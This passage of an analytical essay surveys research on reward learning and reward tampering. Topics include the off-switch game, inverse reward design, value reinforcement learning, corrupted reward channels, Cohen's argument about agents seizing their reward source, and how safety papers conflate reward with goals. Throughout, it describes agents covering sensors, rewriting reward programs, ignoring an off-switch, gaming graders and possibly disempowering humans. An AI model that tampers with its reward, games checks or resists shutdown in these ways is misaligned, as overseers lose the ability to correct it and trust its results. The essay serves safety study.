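The designer who tears down the photograph is an example. Pressing a reward button is another human action and enters the same formula. According to Russell's slides, under the best joint strategies in such a game, the machine has an incentive to ask questions first and the human has an incentive to teach.

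The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to shutting a machine down. In alignment researcher Rohin Shah's summary, the machine can take an action of unknown value u, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to u being +10 and 0.4 to u being −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6 if the human always allows the good action and prevents the bad one, and 4 if the human errs a fifth of the time. But if the machine is 95 per cent sure of the good outcome, it expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from waiting for the same fallible human, so it acts.

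Shah discusses two objections based on the last case. Ryan Carey points out that a machine with a wrong belief about the reward may ignore the switch, which is meant precisely for when everything else has gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a machine will eventually learn all it can about the human's goal, after which it maximises a fixed expected value and has no further reason to defer. Shah replies that this does harm only if the machine has learned the wrong thing, since a machine with correct beliefs already knows that people don't want to die. He thinks both objections are worrying only if designers can't write down even a reasonable prior over reward functions, and he calls that quite a strong claim. That claim seems less strong given the elevator and dumped-dirt examples, where people failed to consider the right function in very simple tasks. Russell answers that the machine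 should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero, but Shah doubts that anyone could compute with such a wide prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function that a designer has already written as evidence of the same kind. They assume that a designer tends to choose a function that produces good behaviour in the environments the designer has in mind. If R̃ is the written function, then

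P(R̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β × V(R̃, θ))

where V is how good, by the standard θ, the behaviour is that R̃ produces in those environments, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good function. Suppose the two-square robot's designer wrote "count the squares the sensor reads as clean" while thinking of a room with no photographs in it. In that room the function leads to cleaning, which is worth 18 on both hypotheses. The designer was therefore equally likely to write it in either case, and the wording is no evidence that readings are what counts. The method then has the agent plan cautiously where the hypotheses disagree. A planner that looks at the worst case compares 18 for cleaning with 0 or 16 for the plans that use the photograph, so it cleans at any p below 1.

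### A house in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer, in small grids where an agent might collect lemons or gemstones. They built a much larger game, with more than 10^400 possible goals, in an environment modelled on the video game Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11×10×10 blocks, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns a reward of 1, and a mistake loses 1.

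Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm from the gridworld study of tampering. An assistant trained with PPO could build a house when it was given the plan, but when the plan was hidden it learned to do almost nothing. They think this happened because most early guesses were wrong and lost points, and because the shared reward also depended on what the human did. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict rewards and human actions separately, then uses those predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. They tested each assistant with a simulated human on 1,000 runs, using houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

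| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With the assistant, real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. Once, it built the walls too high. When the player broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. An agent that counted the broken block only as a lost point would have learned much less.

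This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated goal from what a person does. It is weaker evidence about tampering, because the assistant had no way to alter its reward. Training also relied on the true reward at every step, which designers usually can't compute. Laidlaw and colleagues could compute it because they had each plan in a file. They argue that assistance games remove the incentive for deception, since performance depends on the true reward and not on human approval. That holds only where the trainer can compute the true reward. For programming, they suggest that θ could be a set of tests that the code should pass. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found how often such tests differ from what a person wants.

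### Value reinforcement learning

An ordinary reward signal can also serve as the evidence. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has a set of candidate utility functions u, each with a prior probability C(u). When the agent sees reward r in state s, it updates by

C(u | s, r) = C(u) × [u(s) = r] / Σ C(u′) × [u′(s) = r]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum runs over all the candidates u′. The agent thus discards every function that doesn't give state s the value r.

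This inference step goes badly wrong if the agent can tamper. If the two-square robot uses it and covers the sensor while both squares are dirty, it receives a 2. That state is worth 0 under the floor hypothesis, so the robot rejects that hypothesis and becomes certain that readings count. Because the robot can foresee this, it values covering the sensor at 20 for any initial p above zero, and it prefers covering the sensor to cleaning.

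Everitt and Hutter prove that this happens in general. The functions that remain after the update all give s the value r, so the expected utility of any action equals its expected reward. An agent that uses reward as evidence in this way therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises reward. In their chess example, an agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. The agent could stay in a neutral position worth 0, but it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to 1, because after that reading it will believe that losing was the goal.

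The trouble is that the update takes every number at face value. The earlier robot, which understood the photograph, did not make this mistake, but it needed a correct model of how tampering changes the readings. Everitt and Hutter want to avoid relying on such a model, since designers may be unable to find the sensors in an agent's internal picture of the world. They restrict the agent's choices instead. Let B(r | s) be the probability the agent gives to seeing reward r in state s. Let C(r | s) be the probability, by its beliefs about utility, that s deserves r. The agent may take an action only if

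B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

In the dirty room with the covered sensor, the robot is certain to see a 2 but assigns only probability p to 2 being right for that room. The rule therefore forbids covering the sensor unless p is 1. In the dirty room with the sensor uncovered, the robot expects a 0, and 0 is right under both hypotheses, so the rule allows the robot to start cleaning.

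Under this constraint, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of an action becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

summed over states and candidate functions. The reward has dropped out, and the agent judges each action by what it currently believes about utility. The chess agent now values losing at ⅔×(−1) + ⅓×1 = −⅓ and stays in the neutral position. It can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change what one expects to find there, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like looking while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

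They tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An agent that maximised reward always chose a state where a delusion showed it the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states without delusions. It inferred its prior over utility functions from two states that the experimenters knew were free of tampering.

The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree wherever nobody has tampered. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee that agreement outside a toy problem. The rule also permits some damage. If every candidate function gives the neutral chess position a value of 0, an agent that moves there may jam its reward at 0 without breaking the rule. The agent has no reason to do this, but also no reason to avoid damaging the wire.

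### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well any agent can do if some of the rewards it sees are false. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function turns the true reward into the observed one. An agent is measured by its regret, how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything from the start.

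Their first theorem is a "no free lunch" result. If every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, the regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For example, a house robot finds that it gets the maximum reward for standing in the shower. The water may have short-circuited its sensor, but the reward for baking cakes could be the false one instead, and the robot cannot tell which is false from the rewards it receives.

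They admit that the result is unsurprising, since it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true reward. The second theorem is more damaging to Russell's proposal. Suppose the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, can go anywhere and stay there, and has many states with high true reward to choose from. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses it only as evidence about true reward. In some environments of this kind, both suffer nearly the worst possible regret. The second agent has no incentive to be deceived, but it takes one particular observed value as the best sign of a high true reward. If that value occurs in a corrupt state, the agent goes there and stays.

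The robot with two hypotheses avoided this because it knew how a photograph affects a sensor. An agent without such knowledge needs better data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no observation from another state can contradict a falsely high reward. Suppose there are two rooms, at most one of which corrupts the signal, and the agent sees a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or both 0 if the second room is corrupt, or both 1 if the first one is. Now suppose the agent can learn the rewards of both rooms from each room, and both times it gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second. These must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both rooms to be corrupt.

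Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. They prove that the evidence-using agent's average regret falls to zero if it can learn about each state either from some place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt ones. In the second case, most of the places must be uncorrupted. People could provide such feedback by evaluating situations carefully while the agent is back in the laboratory. Stories would also work, because the agent can hear a story about a place from almost anywhere. A reviewer who reads an agent's transcript afterwards provides the same general kind of feedback, but the July agents' edits show that the transcript must also come from a safe place.

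Watching what people do is a borderline case because a human's choice mostly gives information about nearby states, so the agent may have only a few viewpoints on each one. Everitt and colleagues describe a state in which the agent always misreads the human's action, and no other state gives evidence of the human's preferences. The agent concludes that the human likes the corrupt state and stays there. Assistance games can fail in the same way. The theorem also covers only corruption that depends on where the agent is, so it doesn't cover a person who judges wrongly everywhere, who would mislead the agent from every viewpoint.

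An agent without better data can optimise less. A quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold, and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and the same favourable conditions hold as before, its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and several goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9.

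| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which favours high estimates but chooses with more randomness | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising agent, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

Random choice alone is not enough, since the softmax agent still spent most of its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did far better on average, but its true reward varied widely between runs, presumably because an unlucky draw leaves it on the corrupt tile for the rest of the run. Quantilising also depends on honest solutions being common. If a capable agent knows one way to clean a floor and a hundred ways to fake a reading, as it may, choosing among them at random would nearly always select a fake.

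### The message and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent could reach the wrong conclusion even with an honest and attentive designer. Cohen explains the set-up in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A hypothetical magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Because the box is always right, the set-up assumes away the problem of choosing M.

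The agent can explain its rewards with two models. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. In the proximal model, it is the number that arrives through the camera. The two models agree as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. Suppose the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays a different number. The distal model predicts the number on the box, the proximal model predicts a 1, and the agent receives a 1. This result refutes the distal model, but no test could refute the proximal model, because it equates the reward with whatever number arrives through the camera.

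How far this affects Russell's agent depends on how its hypotheses relate to its observations. An agent that takes every number as truthful will abandon the distal model as soon as it tries the card, just as the unconstrained value learner abandoned the clean floor. An agent whose hypotheses include an account of how the numbers arise expects the 1 whichever model is true, so it learns nothing from seeing it and keeps its prior.

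Human behaviour doesn't remove the ambiguity completely. The Future of Life Institute's profile page *Michael Cohen* extends the claim to any physical system that produces observations the agent treats as evidence about its goal. The designer who tore down the photograph gave the robot strong evidence against the reading hypothesis. But a third hypothesis, that high readings count as long as nobody notices the photograph, would still fit what the designer did. The robot rejects it only if it already considered such a designer implausible.

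The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what learning costs and gains.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model.
4. An experiment that separates the two models is possible and cheap.
5. An agent with enough ways of acting can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
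6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents where winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tests the proximal model and acts on it. The last two are about whether it can take control of its reward and keep people from stopping it. Cohen expects the result to be human extinction. In one version of the abstract, the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". In another, Cohen and colleagues claim only that, given a few assumptions, the agent will face a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the third assumption is about what the agent believes before it has any data.

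Critics who share Turner's view reply that an agent can consider a hypothesis without acting on it, like a monk who refuses a drug that he knows would feel good. Cohen responds with a case in which a developer puts an agent into one unfamiliar video game after another and lets it play each 50 times. To do well, the agent has to form ideas about what produces reward, test them and act on the best one. Cohen sees no reason why an agent that had learned to do this would do it only in games. The critics answer that people also learn new games quickly, starting from ideas about what usually counts as success.

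Cohen's example shows that some agents must reason about the source of their reward, but not that they will prefer the proximal model when the two models conflict, because winning and receiving the reward always go together in an ordinary game. The late o3 checkpoint is a small real example of the ambiguity, since it sometimes concluded that its developers wanted it to exploit the hint about its grader.

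The third assumption is the weakest. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only seen chessboards would probably have a large bias towards the distal model, since a world made of chess is much simpler to describe than a world containing a computer that simulates chess. He expects the bias to disappear in agents that model the real world. But a language model is first trained on a lot of human text, in which people want clean floors far more often than they want high sensor readings. That could give it a strong bias towards the distal model, and Cohen would have to explain why later training removes it. The same text also describes reward hacking, so the bias may be weaker than one would like.

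Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the conclusion and raise concerns about each. The five are short planning horizons, imitating people, quantilisation, risk aversion, and inferring goals from behaviour. A short horizon makes the fourth assumption less likely to hold, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. But many developers want agents that plan far ahead.

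### Steering what one learns

An agent that learns its goal while acting can also influence which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 with the banker goal and 1 with the doctor goal.

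If the parents always agree, the question is harmless, because a child who doesn't know the answer can find it out by asking either of them. But if the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and a child who maximises reward asks the mother.

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every goal it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 2 points under either goal. Asking the father is then better under both, scoring 10 instead of 8 under the banker goal and 1 instead of −1 under the doctor goal. The child still asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banker goal and a score of 8, while asking the father leads to the doctor goal and a score of 1.

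An unriggable process keeps the expected goal the same whatever the agent does. The paper's chess example shows that this isn't always enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

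The restriction in value reinforcement learning resembles unriggability, since it keeps the agent's average belief about utility the same whichever action it takes. The chess example suggests that a condition on averages may still allow some manipulation when an agent acts more than once. The stronger requirement is that the learning process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts about the environment. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on a counterfactual.

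In theory, an assistance game already meets the stronger requirement. What the human wants, θ, is set at random before anyone acts, so the assistant can learn it but can't change it. In practice, someone has to supply the model of how people with different wants behave. If that model leaves out the effect of leading questions, the cleaning robot that uses them to steer its owner towards choosing quiet will treat the owner's answer as evidence about θ.

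## How often safety writing treats the two as one

Russell's proposal and Cohen's objection both depend on the difference between what a person wants and the reward the agent receives. Writers on AI safety sometimes miss that difference because they use "reward" for both, and for other things too. This does harm only where it changes a conclusion, so we can't judge how serious the problem is from word choice alone.

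### Four ways to merge the terms

The simplest form of this confusion is to treat the performance measure and the reward function as the same thing, for example by saying that a designer "rewards the two-square robot for a clean floor" when the reward function counts sensor readings.

Some writing also conflates the reward function with the delivered signal, although the two can differ, for example when a wire breaks. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) observes that many texts on reinforcement learning define both a reward function and a reward signal. Some of these texts make the two identical, while others treat them as fundamentally different. In the latter, the signal gives only limited and perhaps distorted information about a "true reward function", which holds people's real goals for the agent. Holtman doesn't name or count the texts. His description also shows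 how one conflation can lead to another, since a function that defines people's real goals is what Russell and Norvig call a performance measure.

Writers can also treat reward as the trained agent's goal. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) gives an example similar to Turner's red goal. An agent that learned to reach the red exit doors of its training mazes may seek other red objects when the doors are blue, so its training reward doesn't determine its goal.

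Finally, safety writing treats reward functions and utility functions as one. *Utility versus Reward function*, a forum post, defines a reward function over sequences of actions and observations and a utility function over states of the world. An agent receives reward but not utility, and can only make some states more probable than others.

The two kinds of function can still produce the same behaviour. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) note in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that even when an agent sees only part of the state, some reward function of its actions and observations is equivalent to the true objective. Suppose square B starts out clean half the time, and the robot can't tell from A whether it is clean. Suppose also that the reward at each step is the expected number of clean squares, given everything the robot has seen and done. A robot that cleans A and stays there receives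 1.5 on each of ten steps, or 15 in all. Its score on M is 20 if B was clean and 10 if B was dirty, which also averages 15. A robot that goes to B and cleans it if necessary averages 19 on both the reward and M. But this reward depends on the whole history and on a correct model of the room, and Amodei and colleagues warn that such functions are often too hard to use in practice.

### A test for harm

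A reader can test whether treating the two as one affects an argument by replacing "reward" with the exact term meant and checking whether the conclusion still follows. One argument to test is that a robot maximises reward, covering its sensor brings more reward than cleaning, and so the robot will cover the sensor.

| Exact reading of "the robot maximises reward" | Does it follow that the robot will cover the sensor? |
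|---|---|
| It acts so as to score highest on M | No, because cleaning at once scores 18 and covering the sensor first scores at most 16 |
| Its training algorithm makes actions more likely when a high signal follows them | Only if the robot tries the photograph often enough in training |
| It ranks plans by the signal it predicts it will receive | Yes |
| It ranks plans by a utility function that counts clean squares | No, for the same reason as with M |

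The argument is sound for one kind of agent but seems to cover all of them because it uses the same word throughout. If a substitution fails, the argument is missing a premise. The conclusion may still be true, since other evidence could supply that premise.

Writers who distinguish the terms can fail the test too. Mikulik argues that reward can't be a policy's objective because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward signal, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to". In exact terms, the premise is that the policy doesn't take the delivered number as input. That is true of many policies, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People pursue the good opinion of others without being able to read their minds, and a language model can learn about reward from documents. Mikulik's maze example supports the weaker claim that one can't assume reward is the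 objective.

### What people have counted

There appears to be no published count of how often safety writers treat the performance measure and the reward as one, and the nearest studies count words. *AI safety* (2020) estimated the size of research topics by searching for publications. Its query for reward hacking accepts any work that mentions AI and "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" or "reward gaming", so it counts a paper about a boat that goes in circles the same as a paper about an agent that rewrites its reward program. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which terms stand out in the titles and abstracts of safety papers and which occur together. The map shows that safe reinforcement learning is a prominent theme, but it doesn't show what any author meant by "reward".

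Mikulik wrote in 2019 that people rarely distinguish a reward signal from an agent's utility function. This was the impression of someone who knew the literature, but it doesn't show how often safety writing in general treats the two as one.

The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* sorts about ten works by how they use the term "reward hacking". In some, it refers to what the post calls misspecified-reward exploitation, where reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns high reward but that the developers didn't want to reward. In others, it refers to "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. The post gives these works as examples, so the sorting doesn't show which meaning is more common.

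A faulty reward and cheating often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model may learn to flatter people because its reward model gives flattery higher scores, without cheating on any task. A model may also learn to cheat from documents about cheating, even if no faulty reward encouraged it. The distinction affects what a developer should do, because repairing the tests used in training helps if a faulty reward caused the cheating but may do nothing otherwise.

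In a footnote quoted in a comment on the same post, METR explains that it follows common usage in calling cheating by the models it evaluates "reward hacking", although the models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the models learned to cheat for reward in training and that the habit carried over. The post's author replies that this is plausible but not the only explanation, because sound training that teaches persistence might also lead a model to cheat when a task is too hard.

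A proper count would need close reading. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) did this for a related question. It examined the reward functions in ten papers on self-driving cars, then looked at nine more in less depth because the first ten were so consistent. Some details of the first ten were available only from the papers' authors. A count of what authors mean by "reward" would face the same difficulty, since a passage often doesn't make the meaning clear.

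### Ten passages

Ten well-known or recent texts give some idea of the range of ways safety writing treats the performance measure and the reward. They are a convenience sample, neither random nor fixed before reading, and each contributes only one or two passages. A passage counts as separating the two terms if it draws the distinction its conclusion depends on. Treating them as one counts as harmless if the conclusion still holds when one term replaces the other.

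The clearest harmful case is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage that Turner quotes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning methods typically create a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He infers that such a system tends towards wireheading as it becomes more intelligent, and that reinforcement learning therefore looks unpromising. Wireheading is a real danger for a planner that ranks outcomes by predicted reward, but many methods adjust a policy without creating such a planner. Bostrom's conclusion about reinforcement learning as a whole therefore depends on treating the designer's performance measure and the reward the agent receives as the same thing.

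Turner calls the passage nonsense and points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has become one of the best tools for making AI systems behave well. But he also overstates his case when he writes that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. Later experiments on o3 checkpoints have weakened that claim. For some models, they provide part of the premise missing from Bostrom's argument, but they don't establish Bostrom's claim that the tendency is inherent in the method.

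*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is harder to classify. Amodei and colleagues define reward hacking broadly and list six ways it can arise, only one of which involves an agent physically tampering with the mechanism that produces its reward. In discussing that one, they carefully separate the function from the signal. They write that even an abstract score "must be computed somewhere", so no physical device can implement an objective perfectly if the agent can replace the device.

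"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is less precise about what agents want. It says that an agent that has found an easy way to hack its reward won't be inclined to stop. The conclusion still holds without any reference to inclination, because training keeps strengthening a hack for as long as it yields high reward. The paper also warns that an agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm people who provide its reward. This claim is less clear-cut, since it holds for a planner that predicts reward but not for every trained policy. A weaker form of the warning still holds, which is enough for a paper that proposes research problems.

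*AI Finds A Way* (2026) also merges terms, but harmlessly. It divides reward hacking into cases where "the reward signal itself is flawed" and cases where the agent exploits bugs in its environment. "Signal" here means the reward function, since the next words describe behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules. A reader who took "signal" literally would check how the reward reaches the agent, but the text goes on to advise revising what the agent is rewarded for, which is the right fix for a faulty function.

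*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts both specification gaming and reward tampering under the heading "Reward hacking", but assesses the evidence for each separately. It notes that the models in the tampering study changed their own reward functions in less than 1 per cent of cases in held-out test environments, and that the training that led to this was artificial. It concludes that neither study shows how readily the behaviour would appear in realistic use, and the shared heading does not affect that conclusion.

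The other texts make the distinction their arguments require. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the designer's standard the "true reward function" but gives it and the proxy different symbols. It defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. In the two-square room with an accurate sensor and no photograph, the two returns are always equal, so the proxy is unhackable. With the photograph, a robot can raise its proxy return from 18 to 20 while its score on M falls from 18 to 0. "Performance measure" could replace "true reward function" in the definition wherever a reward function can express the measure, and according to the reward hypothesis, one always can.

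*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to record a system's performance on its real task separately from its training reward. In one example, a drone rewarded for covering users with a signal hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. The text also states that the policy optimises the implemented reward, which blurs the difference between the policy's aim and the algorithm's, but the advice depends only on the gap between the reward and the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward during training from gaming a task after release. It measures gaming after release in eight settings, three of them coding tasks, and treats reward exploitation during training as a likely cause that would need its own evidence.

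Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, distinguish the outcome a designer intends, the specification meant to express it, and the physical form of that specification, such as a reward function stored on a computer or preferences in a person's head. In their example, a traffic system can earn high reward either by giving useful directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudging changes the preferences the system was supposed to serve.

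Holtman is the most exact of the ten. He describes a planner whose reward function reads the number in a computer's input registers, where a sensor reports how many paperclips the planner has made. The planner therefore optimises the register value, and making paperclips is only one way to raise it. Because he specifies what the planner optimises, he can calculate what tampering is worth. He caps the reading at, say, 5,000 per step, which limits a plan's total reward to B. He then adds burglar-alarm sensors and a penalty of 200 times B for setting them off. A tampering plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the alarm has an expected gain of at most 0.99B and an expected penalty of 2B, so the planner does better by not tampering. The calculation assumes that the planner predicts the alarm correctly.

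| Text | Deciding words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal" | Conclusion rests on the merger |
| Amodei and colleagues | "it won't be inclined to stop" | Harmless merger |
| *AI Finds A Way* | "the reward signal itself is flawed" | Harmless merger |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | "Reward hacking", as a heading for gaming and tampering | Harmless merger |
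| Krakovna and colleagues | "Any task specification has a physical manifestation" | Separates |
| Holtman | "an input register value optimizer" | Separates |
| Skalse and colleagues | "poor performance according to the true reward function" | Separates |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | "not the intent imagined by the designer" | Separates |
| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | "deployment-time specification gaming" | Separates |
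| METR's footnote | "the model doesn't receive any reward corresponding to its scores" | Separates |

Of the ten passages on this list, six separate the two terms, three merge them harmlessly, and one draws a conclusion that depends on merging them. The list probably makes the field look more careful than it is, because most of the passages come from places where a text defines its terms, and authors are most careful there. Bostrom's passage, on the other hand, is on the list because Turner had already criticised it.

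### Turner's corrections

Turner has corrected himself as well as others. In a 2019 review of a book by Russell, he wrote about reward functions as if they specified goals. He later added a note at the top calling this a misconception that can badly damage a reader's understanding of how AI works. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking because he thought of reinforcement learning as producing reward-maximisers.

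He also nearly issued a mistaken correction. By 2025, so many people were reporting "reward hacking" in language models that he drafted a post conceding that one of his predictions had partly failed. He then realised that nearly all the reports described models finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to unit tests into the code, whereas his prediction was about models that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. Because the same word was used for both, he had almost taken evidence about one as evidence about the other.

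Turner blames much of the confusion on the word "reward". He thinks people would worry less about reward hacking if the signal had never had a name that suggests something desirable. He guesses that control theorists in the 1950s spoke of minimising cost, that reinforcement learning researchers later wrote that the point was to maximise reward, and that Bostrom repeated the phrase. He also objects to using the boat race to illustrate a future AI that decides to maximise its own reward, because training directly strengthened the boat's circling, whereas the imagined AI would be pursuing something that training had never directly strengthened.

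Turner would like people to stop saying that a reward function represents a goal, which goes further than these arguments require. In the two-square room with an accurate sensor, the return equals M for every sequence of actions, so the phrase has a clear meaning that anyone can check. He is right that this doesn't show what goal a trained robot will pursue.

### Reward as the goal by definition

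A reinforcement learning researcher might answer that the performance measure and the reward are already the same thing. In the standard mathematical model of a decision problem, the best policy is defined as the one with the highest expected return, so within the problem the reward function is the goal. Dewey used the same kind of definition when he argued that reinforcement learners would seize control of their rewards, and his argument holds for agents that fit the definition.

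The defence is a good one for research on algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues accept that when researchers use video games to compare algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole. Finding one is even a good sign, since it shows that the algorithm can solve the problem as stated. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which was a correct solution to the stated problem.

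It was useless to anyone who wanted the blocks stacked. A better reward would also require the red block to be right side up, with its bottom face lined up with the top of the blue block. The definition determines which policy is best for a given reward function, but not whether the designer chose the right function.

The defence also assumes that the agent can't affect the specification. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this holds in a sealed simulator but not in the real world. Suppose the two-square robot can rewrite its counting program. Its best policy then depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the modeller includes the program and defines reward as the number it delivers, rewriting the program is the best policy by definition. If the modeller leaves the program out, the best policy is to clean, but the model no longer describes the robot.

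The definition also does not cover what training produces, because a trained policy need not be the best one. Holtman shows that every policy maximises some reward function, so saying this of a trained policy tells us little about it. For any policy, one can write a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise, so even a robot that sits still in a dirty room maximises some reward function.
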